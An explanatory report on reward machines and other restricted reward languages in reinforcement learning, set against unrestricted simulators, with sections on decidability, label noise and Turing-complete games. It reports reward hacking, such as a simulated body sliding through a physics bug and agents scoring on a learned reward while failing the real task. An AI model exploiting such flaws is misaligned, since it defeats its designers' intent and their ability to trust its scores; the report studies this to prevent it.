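# Restricted reward languages on top of unrestricted simulators and environments

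## Rewards, environments and the case for weaker languages

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, and training makes the behaviour that led to high numbers more frequent. The rule that turns events into numbers is the reward function, and somebody has to write it. They can use a deliberately weak language, so that a computer can answer questions about the rule before training begins, such as whether it can ever give a reward. The environment in which the program acts is rarely limited in this way. It may be a video game, a physics engine, a copy of a spreadsheet application or an actual warehouse, and learning programs have collected reward through faults in such environments. It is an open question how much a restricted reward language helps when the environment is unrestricted, and the tools for answering it come mostly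 from the theory of computation and computer security.

### The training loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the standard setup in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step the learner, called the agent, receives a description of the current state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. It earns one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The robot isn't told how to divide its time. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, towards whatever earns more points over the long run.

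Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write the same loop as five items: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function r, a transition function p and a discount factor γ. The value p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the number the agent earns for that move. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent chooses a in state s. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The environment is p, which covers everything that turns the agent's actions into new states and observations. One can restrict the language for r without restricting p, and this report is about that arrangement.

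Common usage does not clearly separate rewards from environments. Sutton and Barto's textbook treats the reward as coming from the environment, because it counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. They argue that the reward computation defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to alter. Designers have to ensure this, which takes work when the agent has a command line on the machine that scores it. Widely used software also combines the two. In Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for such environments, a single function, step(), takes the agent's action and returns both the next observation and the reward. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Env*, accurately describes an environment as having "arbitrary behind-the-scenes dynamics", since step() can run any code a programmer can write. A note on the older signal for ending an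 episode gives some ordinary reasons for one to end, such as the agent solving the task, time running out, or "the physics simulation has entered an invalid state".

The loop is the same for large language models. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. A model receives a task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader scores the model's attempt, and the training procedure updates the model's weights to reinforce what scored well. The grader serves as the reward function, and may be as simple as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a reference answer. The environment is everything else, such as a code repository with an operating system around it, or a working imitation of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal.

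Judging roughly by price, an environment is usually much larger than a task, meaning a prompt together with its grader. Barber and Denain report that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and a good replica of something as complex as Slack costs about $300,000, while a single task mostly costs between $200 and $2,000. Environments are not always well made. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone generates "a buggy website which isn't useful".

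Bugs matter more in training environments than in most software, because training reinforces whatever scored well, however the score came about. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls an early case in which a simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk used a simulator bug to slide along horizontally instead. Sutton and Barto mention that researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding them in proportion to their forward motion. Under such a reward, sliding forward scores as well as walking. An environment exploit is behaviour that earns reward by using something the environment does that its designers did not intend.

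The scooting body's problem differs from a plain mistake in the reward. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. There the chessboard works correctly but the rule rewards the wrong thing, so the remedy is a better rule. With the scooting body, the rule may be reasonable and the fault lies in the physics. A check that looks only at the reward function might catch the chess mistake, but it is much harder to see how it could catch a fault in the physics.

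### What an algorithm can decide

Mathematicians established in the 1930s that there are limits to what a computer can check about a rule. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, since an algorithm can try dividing it by each smaller number greater than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) traces the idea of decidability to David Hilbert's hope for a procedure that would settle every mathematical statement, and to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which helped to show that no such procedure exists. Turing described an idealised machine with a finite table of rules and an endless tape to write on, and showed that one such machine can run the program of any other. A language or device is Turing-complete if it can do the same, and so carry out any computation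 that a computer with unlimited memory could. Python, Java and C are all Turing-complete.

Two results about such languages matter for rewards. The halting problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this to every question about what programs do, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-statement, are still easy to answer.

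Even a short program can be hard to analyze. The encyclopedia's example searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could have said whether it stops. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

Both theorems rule out a general checker that is always right. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and for plenty of programs this is easy. It is also possible to build a checker that errs in one direction only, rejecting every bad program along with some good ones. But if a laboratory writes its reward functions in ordinary Python, no tool can take an arbitrary one and always report correctly whether it ever returns more than one point, or whether it agrees with last week's version on every input. Restricting the language shrinks the set of programs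 the tool has to handle, and if the set is small enough, the same question can become decidable.

### The rule of least power

The best-known argument for choosing a weaker language comes from the design of the Web. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) advises people who publish on the Web to use the least powerful language that suits the purpose. Berners-Lee invented the Web, and the architecture group of its standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium, approved the text as a formal finding.

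The two arrange computer languages along a scale. At the weak end are plain descriptions, such as HTML or the contents of a database. Next come languages with a little logic, such as access control lists and regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. On their account, PDF is nearly Turing-complete, and some versions of SQL, the database query language, are fully Turing-complete, though their design leads people not to use them that way. General programming languages such as Haskell, Java and C are at the far end. Languages further along the scale can compute more, but one typically cannot find out what a program written in them will do "without actually running it". It is easy to see what a one-line program that prints 2+2 will do, but you would probably have to run an arbitrary program to find out, possibly for a very long time.

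Their example is a weather report. If the publisher releases it as plain data, other people's software can tabulate it, average it or combine it with other data. A search engine cannot even identify the page as being about weather if the figures exist only inside a Java applet.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn add that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure. A correct regular-expression processor lacks many of the security weaknesses that come with a general language like C++, and any remaining problems are easier to find because the programs are easier to analyse. Their caveat, which designers of reward languages should take seriously, is that the language must be powerful enough to solve the problem, and that clumsy workarounds for one that is too limited add their own complexity and confusion.

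The rule is also narrower than its reputation suggests. When contributors to a mailing list turned it into advice to implement everything in the least powerful way, Mendelsohn (2012) objected that this was "way too strong". He wrote that the finding is about information on the Web, and that its point is that using JavaScript there often has drawbacks. His reasoning can still be used to argue for a rule of least power for rewards, but he can't be cited as endorsing one.

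Security researchers had by then gone further than he did. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats all the valid inputs to a program as a language, and the code that reads them as a machine for recognising that language. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that if the input language is too powerful, telling valid input from invalid becomes undecidable, so no amount of testing will make a program's checks match what its programmers believe they check. They advise keeping both the input language and the code that reads it as weak as the job allows, because an attacker can use any extra computational power.

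SQL illustrates their argument. Attackers have long smuggled commands into databases through web forms, while developers have tried to filter them out with regular expressions, which are too weak to recognise SQL. A later addition to SQL made it Turing-complete, so reliable filtering became impossible in general. Sassaman and colleagues endorse defining a small, safe subset of SQL for each application and generating a parser for exactly that subset. Researchers still pursue this approach. The programme of the field's twelfth workshop, LangSec (2026), includes Hugo O'Connor's language for messages between AI agents, which lets agents add vocabulary but keeps every message within a class of languages that a simple parser can recognise.

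### Which part to restrict

None of these authors was writing about rewards, so applying their arguments to rewards is an inference, though a natural one. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that artificial agents do not perceive reward by nature, and that "someone must program those reward functions" even for an agent in the physical world. Programmers then usually give the agent the function as a black box, which it can query but not inspect, much like the applet with the weather inside. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead propose the reward machine, a small finite-state machine that gives reward as events occur. Their motive was not safety but faster learning, which they hoped to achieve by letting agents see the structure of the task. However, a checking program can also read a reward written this way.

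The caveat about strength also applies to reward languages. Reward machines cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a place. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, treat this as a defect and fix it with a richer language that has memory for counters and parameters, though the resulting machines may have infinitely many states. They present the extra power as a protection, since a more exact statement of the task leaves less room for a misspecified reward. This conflicts with the principle of least power, but it has some merit, because a designer whose language cannot express the real task will reward a proxy that the agent will then pursue.

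The comparison with LangSec is also awkward. LangSec treats input as dangerous, so it calls for keeping the code that first handles that input simple. In training, the counterpart of hostile input is the agent's actions, because training selects for whatever actions get results. Those actions go into the environment, and the reward function receives only the environment's output. Read this way, LangSec is an argument for restricting the environment first and the reward second, which is the reverse of what a restricted reward language does.

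The first of three possible answers is that a restricted reward achieves little unless the environment is restricted too. Whether an agent can collect the points without doing the job depends on which states it can reach, and the environment's program determines those states. If the environment can be any program, Rice's theorem applies to it in full, however simple the reward is. Sassaman and colleagues lean this way in their own field, where they want minimal computing power "all the way from the application protocol to hardware".

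On the second, a restricted reward is worth having by itself. It can rule out a class of mistakes in the rule, such as the one in the chess program. It also gives people a short, exact statement of what the designers meant to reward, which they can compare with the agent's behavior when it does something odd. The same article also supports this more modest view. It says that a provably correct parser greatly reduces the surface open to attack, though it "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable".

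The third answer is that the power of the language is the wrong thing to limit. A simulator can have a hole in its floor whether its author wrote it in C or in a much weaker language, and an engineer may be able to prove a good deal about one carefully built program in a Turing-complete language. Even Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn concede that power has many dimensions, and that Haskell programs may be easier to analyse than equivalent ones in Java or C, although all three languages can compute the same things.

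## What can be proved about a reward written in a restricted language

A reward machine can describe a task with several stages and still be small enough for a person to check exhaustively by hand. The check is a search through a finite graph, and its result holds whatever environment the agent is in. But the machine's inputs come from separate code, which nobody restricts in the same way.

### How a reward machine works

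A designer first picks a finite set P of labels, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state, such as "has the key". At each step, the machine's input is the set of labels that are true. With n labels there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so two labels give four: neither, only the first, only the second, or both.

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine as a finite set U of states, a starting state u₀, a set F of terminal states where the machine stops, and two functions, δᵤ and δᵣ. If the machine is in state u and the input is σ, it moves to state δᵤ(u, σ) and outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ). The machine's states are separate from the environment's states and record progress on the task. In their running example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in its "has coffee" state and nothing if it is still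 in its starting state. If the robot steps on a decoration and breaks it, the episode ends with no reward.

The machine's inputs come from a labelling function, L, which takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns the set of labels that hold. At each training step, the environment moves from s to s′, the labelling function computes σ = L(s, a, s′), and the machine takes σ as input, outputs a reward and updates its state. The sequence of inputs over one episode is a label trace, and with a simple machine the reward depends only on this trace.

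Only simple reward machines, which output a number at each step, are a restricted language in the useful sense. Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a general kind, which outputs a whole reward function at each step, and that function may read the full state of the environment. They point out that a general machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the latest transition. A designer could put arbitrary Python inside it, and Rice's theorem would apply again.

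### Questions an algorithm can settle

The most basic question is whether the machine can ever give a positive reward. An algorithm can answer this by treating the machine as a graph, with an arrow for each combination of state and input, and searching outwards from u₀ for an arrow with a positive reward. The search always ends because there are at most |U| × 2ⁿ arrows. If it finds such an arrow, the path to it is an example of a trace that earns reward. If it doesn't, no agent can ever earn reward, and the designer has made a mistake.

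A laboratory that cleans up an old reward machine can check whether the new version always gives the same rewards as the old one. The algorithm runs both machines on the same inputs and tracks the pair of states they are in. The combined machine is called a product automaton, and if the two machines have 5 and 8 states, it has at most 40. The algorithm explores every reachable pair and looks for an input on which the machines give different rewards. If it finds one, it can output a trace that separates the two rewards. If it checks every reachable pair and finds none, the rewards are equivalent on all traces, including traces far longer than any it followed. This works because a machine's future rewards depend only on its current state and later inputs, so after two traces reach the same pair, the same inputs produce the same rewards.

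*On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) proves that equivalence remains decidable when the machines move at random and are compared by their expected total reward on each sequence of inputs. It also places the problem in NC, the class of problems that a computer with many parallel processors can solve very quickly.

For safety, the most useful question is whether every trace that earns a reward satisfies some stated property. The designer writes the property as another small automaton, which reads the same labels as the reward machine but gives no reward. The algorithm builds the product of the two and searches for a reachable pair of states in which the reward machine gives a reward although the property has failed. Properties can concern amounts as well as events. *A Unifying Approach to Product Constructions for Quantitative Temporal Inference*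 (2024) combines a reward machine with a bound on the total it accumulates, which gives a single automaton for the whole requirement. It then combines that automaton with a Markov chain, which models the environment with fixed transition probabilities, and only this last step requires information about the environment.

### A key and an exit

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. One cell holds a key and another is the exit. Label k means that the robot has the key, and label d means that it is at the exit. The designers want to pay 1 point when the robot has had the key and later reaches the exit. Their reward machine has three states:

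- In u₀ the robot has not had the key. An input that contains k moves the machine to u₁. Nothing pays.
- In u₁ the robot has had the key. An input that contains d moves the machine to u₂ and pays 1. Other inputs change nothing and pay 0.
- In u₂ the task is over. The machine stays there and pays 0.

The property to check is that k comes before the rewarded d, meaning that whenever the machine gives a reward, k was true at some earlier step. A two-state automaton can track whether k has occurred. It starts in q₀, moves to q₁ the first time an input contains k, and stays there. The property fails if the machine ever gives a reward while this automaton is in q₀.

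Three states times two gives six possible pairs. The search starts from (u₀, q₀) and tries all four inputs at each new pair. Each entry in the following table shows the next pair and the reward.

| Current pair | Neither label | Only k | Only d | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u₀, q₀) | (u₀, q₀), 0 | (u₁, q₁), 0 | (u₀, q₀), 0 | (u₁, q₁), 0 |
| (u₁, q₁) | (u₁, q₁), 0 | (u₁, q₁), 0 | (u₂, q₁), 1 | (u₂, q₁), 1 |
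| (u₂, q₁) | (u₂, q₁), 0 | (u₂, q₁), 0 | (u₂, q₁), 0 | (u₂, q₁), 0 |

The search reaches only three of the six pairs. Each of the others combines a state in which k has been true with one in which it has not, so no sequence of inputs leads there. The machine gives a reward in two of the table's twelve entries, both in the row for (u₁, q₁), where k has already been true. The table alone therefore proves that every rewarded trace satisfies the property. It also proves that no trace receives more than 1 point, because both rewarded entries lead to a pair from which no further reward is possible.

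A failed check is just as informative. Suppose a designer had mistakenly written "k or d" on the arrow from u₀ to u₁. One step at the exit would lead to the pair (u₁, q₀), and a second would earn the point. The algorithm would report a two-step trace in which d is true twice and k is never true. This is the same sort of mistake as rewarding a chess program for captures. The designer would find it without running the grid.

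The designers can also check a stricter property, that the robot still has the key when it collects the point. Here the algorithm finds a counterexample, a trace with k at the first step and d alone at the second. The robot may have picked up the key, dropped it and walked to the exit. Whether this can happen depends on whether the grid lets the robot drop things, which the reward machine does not specify. The designers can check the grid's rules or simply change the arrow out of u₁ to require both labels.

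### All traces and reachable traces

The proof in the table covers every possible sequence of the four inputs. Any environment, together with its labelling function, can produce only sequences from this set, so the theorem holds for the 10 by 10 grid, for a physics engine full of bugs and for a real robot in a warehouse. Nobody has to examine the environment to prove the theorem, and no change to the environment can make it false, provided that the machine that computes the agent's reward in training is the one the designers checked.

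Only results that hold for every trace carry over to every environment. If the algorithm finds only that some trace earns reward, that trace may not be reachable in a particular environment, meaning that no sequence of the agent's actions can produce it. For example, the key-and-exit machine can give reward, but not in a grid where a wall surrounds the key.

Researchers who generate tasks automatically often run into this problem. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) wrote tasks as reward machines and paired them with randomly generated grids of up to six rooms. Most pairs were impossible to solve. For example, a task might require opening a red door in a grid with no doors. Building tasks only from objects in the grid helps, but a key may still be out of reach. The researchers note that guaranteeing a pair is solvable may require solving it first. Their training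 method favours pairs on which the agent's results suggest it can improve, so it doesn't need this guarantee. Agents trained this way did far better on the test problems than agents trained on random pairs, which solved almost none.

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) show in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies* how the two notions of equivalence can differ. They call a label sequence attainable if the environment can produce it with non-zero probability. Two reward machines can give the same rewards on every attainable sequence but differ on others. In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules, and an algorithm inferred the reward machine from the car's experience. The inferred machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on all attainable sequences. The two might disagree on a different road map, because the sequences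 on which they differ could become attainable.

Agreement on attainable sequences is also much harder to guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm will eventually achieve it if each episode lasts at least 2^(m+1) × (r+1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and r the number of states in the true reward machine. The key-and-exit grid has about 200 states, counting each cell once with the key and once without, so with r = 3 each episode would need roughly 10⁶¹ steps. This is a worst-case bound, and in practice their car learned with episodes of 100 steps. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of environment states, whereas the check over all traces had twelve entries and did not involve the environment. A program could still examine every state of a grid this small, but not of most simulators.

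### Where labels come from

The theorem about the key and the exit is strictly about the propositions k and d. It applies to robots and keys only if k is true exactly when the robot has the key, which depends on the labelling function L. The definition of a reward machine does not restrict how L is computed.

In a simulator, the labelling function is usually a few lines of ordinary code. In the driving experiment by Xu and colleagues, the label for stopping at an intersection is true when the chosen action is "stay" and the car's position is on a list of intersections. For the grid, a programmer might set k to true whenever a counter of keys held is above zero. If a bug makes that counter wrap around from 0 to 255, k becomes true even though the agent holds no key, and every entry in the table is still correct.

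A physical robot has no such counter to read, so designers use cameras, range sensors or neural networks, all of which make mistakes. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) give an example with ten cells in which a robot must bring coffee to an office and avoid obstacles. The sensors wrongly report an obstacle on the coffee cell and offices where there are none. The robot makes a correct delivery, but a reward machine that reads the sensors' labels enters its failure state at the second step and gives no reward. Verginis and colleagues observe that no reward machine could express the true reward through those labels, because the labels do not distinguish the real office from the false ones.

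Even a very good sensor can be wrong much of the time when it matters. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it isn't. If the robot could be in any cell with equal probability and the sensor fires, the probability that there is coffee is

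(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

So about a third of detections are false, because cells without coffee are much more common than cells with it. A sensor of the same quality would be wrong in exactly half of its key detections, because only one cell in 100 has the key.

Because the reward machine has memory, one false k moves the key-and-exit machine to u₁ for the rest of the episode, and the robot can then collect its point by walking to the exit without the key. If every step without the key has an independent 1% chance of a false k, the chance of at least one in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

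Parac and colleagues built a system that learns a reward machine from such noisy labels. It draws many plausible clean traces from each noisy one and looks for a small machine that fits most of them, with a penalty for each trace that doesn't fit. Agents that used it did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that relied on a recurrent neural network for memory. However, the method assumes that the agent always knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. This information has to come from a reliable source other than the labels, perhaps a person watching.

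### Acting on uncertain labels

The pattern of labelling errors matters as much as their frequency. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained agents without access to the true labels. The reward machine computed rewards from the true labels during training, but the agent had to estimate the machine's current state from a model's guesses. They compared three ways of making this estimate. The naive method treats the model's best guess as fact. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and revises it at every step, as though errors at different steps were independent. Temporal dependency modelling trains a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history at once.

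In one test, a robot had to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it could not reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. With the naive method, it often dug at a nearby cell that it believed had a 60% chance of gold, counted the result as gold, and left with pyrite. With independent updating, it repeatedly dug in the same place. If a cell has a 30% chance of holding gold, this method raises its estimate to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The true probability stays at 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell held gold in the first place.

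Similar failures appeared in the other environments. A cleaning robot was supposed to enter a kitchen and finish three chores, each of which had a one-in-three chance of being done already. Under independent updating, it wandered around outside until its estimated probability that everything was clean was close to 1. A driving agent with the naive method reversed through an intersection, where its camera could not see the traffic light. The method recorded no violation because the light was red less than half the time. Agents that used temporal dependency modelling avoided these failures and did about as well as agents with the true labels.

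Because the true labels determined the reward in these experiments, the agents gained nothing from their mistakes. Designers outside a simulator often have no true labels and must compute the reward from the same sort of guesses. Had that been done here, the reward machine would have rewarded agents for delivering pyrite mislabeled as gold. The proved property, that the label "gold" always comes before a rewarded delivery, would still have held in every episode.

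Temporal dependency modelling does not easily solve this problem either. Its network estimates the reward machine's state directly, so designers have to train the network separately for each task, and the 2024 paper warns that some transitions may be too rare to learn. If designers also used the network's estimate to decide the reward, the network would replace the part of the system that an algorithm can check.

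### Labels learned from examples

Most researchers avoid these problems by writing the labelling function by hand and reading the simulator's variables. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network on examples to produce the labels, and the reward machine computed the agent's reward from those labels. They tried this in two simulated environments. One was a small grid with coloured triangles and circles, for which they collected 5,000 sequences of random moves. The other was a robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, for which they controlled the arm by hand and recorded 350 sequences. A hand-written function supplied the correct labels for the examples. The agents then trained on new tasks without seeing any true labels or true rewards.

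Scored with the true labels, agents averaged 1.00, 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1 on three grid tasks that each had a final goal. The robot arm averaged 1,538 points for holding up a red box, while the best example in the recordings would have scored 736. It did less well at uncovering and lifting a green box, averaging 0.61 out of 1. The agents had an incentive to exploit errors in the learned labels, so their high true scores are evidence that such labels can remain reliable during training, at least in small environments with few labels.

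Using the same recordings, the researchers also trained a second network to predict the reward for each task directly, without a reward machine. In the robot-arm environment, this produced an agent that scored highly by the network's own estimate but close to zero by the true labels. A few facts about boxes and drawers were evidently easier to learn from 350 examples than what counts as success in a whole task. Designers therefore have a reason to use reward machines even when they don't need proofs, because an explicit rule leaves less for the neural network to get wrong.

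But the agents also received a bonus at each step, based on networks that estimated how close the agent was to its goal. The robot arm almost never opens a drawer by accident, and without a bonus agents scored zero on all three of its tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policies unchanged: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is. The researchers who trained the agents dropped γ because training went better without it, and acknowledged that this gave up some theoretical guarantees. So a theorem about the reward machine covers only part of the reward that such an agent learns from.

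In discussing reward hacking, they similarly concede that labels can be ambiguous, even though a formal language is unambiguous about how the labels combine.

### Rewards that can count

All the checks above rely on the reward machine having finitely many states, which is also why it cannot count without limit. A reward for doing A any number of times and then B the same number of times would need a separate state for each count.

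In the Runtime Monitoring Language, Donnelly and colleagues handle this task with a stored number that rises with each A and falls with each B. In one experiment, an agent read a number N from 1 to 10, then had to visit B, then C, and then make N visits to D. It learned the task for all ten numbers. Agents using an earlier kind of machine with counters, which the experimenters had set up for numbers up to 3, failed on anything larger. Storing values also makes some rules shorter. If the right behaviour depends on whether a count is below some threshold, a reward machine needs more branches as the threshold rises, while a rule with memory stays the same length. A short rule is easier for a person to review, which partly makes up for the loss of some automatic checks.

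How much an algorithm can still check about a reward machine depends on the machine's kind of memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack of symbols, of which the machine can read only the top one. This is enough to match As with Bs. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that the machine can raise, lower and test for zero, and two counters are enough for Turing-completeness. The following results come from classical automata theory.

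| Reward language | Can any trace pay? | Do two rewards agree on all traces? | Does every paid trace satisfy a finite-state property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward machine | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| With a stack | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| With two or more counters | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Runtime Monitoring Language | Open | Open | Open |

Adding a stack removes fewer guarantees than one might expect. Equivalence becomes much harder to decide, and Géraud Sénizergues proved it decidable only in 1997. It is also still possible to check rewarded traces against a property if the property is a finite automaton like the one for the key, but not in general if the property needs its own stack.

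No algorithm can decide, for every reward machine with two counters, whether it can ever give a reward. A designer can make two counters imitate any computer program, advancing it by one step each time a new input arrives, and have the machine give a reward when the program stops. Deciding whether the machine can ever give a reward then means deciding whether the program ever stops, which is the halting problem. Donnelly and colleagues say that the decidability of the Runtime Monitoring Language remains an open question. Its rules can store numbers and branch on them, which gives some reason to expect that it is undecidable.

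These results assume that traces can be arbitrarily long, but training episodes normally have a step limit. Within 1,000 steps, a counter that starts at zero and changes by at most one per step can take only 1,001 values. A machine with three states and two such counters has about three million configurations, which an ordinary computer can search. So designers who need counters can often keep the checks if they fix the step limit in advance and accept a theorem that covers only episodes of that length. A step limit is not enough for a rule that stores arbitrary values from the environment, unless the designers also limit the range of those values, as Donnelly and colleagues did when they stopped at 10.

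## In what sense games, simulators and physics are Turing-complete

Two counters are enough to make a reward language Turing-complete, and a game can contain two counters even if nobody designed it to. A crowd of enemies in one corner of a level can serve as a counter if the player can add an enemy, remove one and check whether any are left. People who call such an environment Turing-complete may mean that it was written in a Turing-complete language such as C++ or Python, which is true of nearly every game and simulator. They may also mean that the environment's dynamics, the rules that take it from one state to the next, can carry out any computation. This is a much stronger claim, which needs a separate proof for each environment and is false for some.

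### The program and the game it runs

A programmer can write noughts and crosses in Python. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A laptop can list them all and work out who can win from each. Rice's theorem still applies to Python programs in general, but once somebody has established this program's states and moves, the language it was written in doesn't affect whether a computer can answer these questions.

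A system with simple rules can still be Turing-complete. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rules fit in a couple of sentences, but Berlekamp, Conway and Guy proved that they can run any program on an unlimited grid.

Proofs of this kind usually start with a machine that is already known to be universal, meaning that it can run any program it receives as input. The researchers show how to represent the machine as a position in the game, and how play moves it forward one step at a time. To also prove that no algorithm can always determine who wins, they have to make a win depend on whether the machine stops.

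### Counting with Goombas

*You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for the four New Super Mario Bros. games and for both Super Mario Maker games, in which players build their own levels. The proof starts from the counter machine, whose halting problem Marvin Minsky proved undecidable in 1961. The machine's program is a list of instructions of four kinds: add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, and halt. In the Mario levels, a counter's value is the number of Goombas, small walking enemies, standing on a particular platform.

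Each counter has three tunnels, one for each operation the program may need to perform on it. In the version for the first Super Mario Maker, the tunnel for adding one makes Mario land on a switch that briefly turns coins into bricks. Above the platform is a corridor with a floor of coins. A pipe at one end keeps producing Goombas, which normally fall through the floor. While the switch is on, the floor is solid, and new Goombas walk along it to a chamber with room for exactly one. When the time runs out, the floor and the chamber's far wall turn back into coins. The Goombas in the corridor fall too low to enter the chamber, while the one inside walks out and drops onto the platform. One-way gates prevent Mario from pressing the switch twice.

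In the tunnel for subtracting one, Mario hits a brick from below. This bounces a trampoline, which throws a Goomba off the end of the platform and onto a ledge above. The Goomba then falls onto a row of spikes too long for Mario to jump, and Mario crosses by bouncing off its head. If the platform was empty, he has nothing to bounce on and dies.

The third tunnel tests for zero. Mario has to jump up through the end of the platform, where a Goomba would be standing if there were any. Touching one from below kills him, so he gets through only if the counter is at zero.

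A level designer can build a conditional jump by placing a fork in front of a counter's subtracting and zero-testing tunnels, since Mario can survive only one of them. For example, a level can add 2 and 3 by starting counter A with two Goombas and counter B with three. A's subtracting tunnel leads to B's adding tunnel and then back to the fork, so Mario goes round twice and leaves through the zero-testing tunnel, with no Goombas on A and five on B.

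Longer programs use the same counter in many places, and Mario always leaves it by the same exit, so the level needs a record of which instruction sent him. Demaine and colleagues give each instruction its own small counter, which Mario increments on his way to the shared counter. On the way back, he can get past only the instruction whose own counter is above zero.

The parts don't have to be precise. In the New Super Mario Bros. games, each pass through the adding tunnel lets one or two Goombas into a counter, because they bunch up as they walk, and subtraction is equally imprecise. Demaine and colleagues therefore store each number n in two counters. They choose the number of passes so that the first counter never holds more than 4n Goombas and the second never holds fewer than 4n. Mario can subtract only if the first counter holds at least four, which guarantees that n is at least 1.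 He can pass the zero test only if the second counter is empty, which guarantees that n is 0.

With these methods, a universal machine with eight counters fits into a single screen of New Super Mario Bros. Wii. The starting numbers of Goombas encode the program, and Mario can reach the exit only if that program halts. The construction requires removing the level timer and the limit on the number of enemies. In the real engine, a pipe stops producing Goombas once eight are on screen.

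Even in the idealised game, a program that tries every sequence of button presses will eventually find a solution to any level that has one. But no algorithm can confirm, for every unsolvable level, that it has no solution. Similarly, a search for exploits in an environment can find one but cannot in general show that none are left.

### Forced moves, patient players and an endless hallway

In the Mario levels the player still makes choices, even if most are fatal. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) instead arranged a position in *Magic: The Gathering*, a two-player card game with more than 20,000 different cards, where every remaining move is forced. The cards then carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine with 2 states and 18 symbols.

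The machine's tape is a row of creatures. A creature's type represents the symbol in a cell, its colour shows whether the cell is to the left or right of the machine's read head, and its toughness, the damage it can take before dying, gives the distance from the head. The cell under the head has toughness 2, its neighbours 3, and so on. At each step one player must cast a spell that reduces every creature's toughness by 2 for the turn, which kills only the creature under the head. The death triggers another card, which creates a new creature. Players can edit the text of cards during a game, so one such card might be changed to read "whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a white Sliver", which encodes the instruction to write symbol 18 and move left on reading symbol 1. Two more spells then raise the toughness of the creatures on one side of the head and lower it on the other, which moves the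 tape by one cell.

If the machine halts, a blue creature appears, giving the first player the last colour needed to win. If it runs forever, the game is a draw under the official rules on endless loops. So no algorithm can determine the outcome of every such position, even though neither player has any decisions left to make.

Churchill and colleagues idealise the game only mildly. They change none of the rules and give a tournament-legal 60-card deck, but the players would need unlimited time and table space. Players who name a number must also write it in ordinary binary, because otherwise a contest to name the bigger number could make even the next position impossible to compute. *Magic* is unusual, though. The paper quotes Demaine and Robert Hearn's earlier observation that almost every game people actually play is trivially decidable, typically because something like the size of the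 board limits it.

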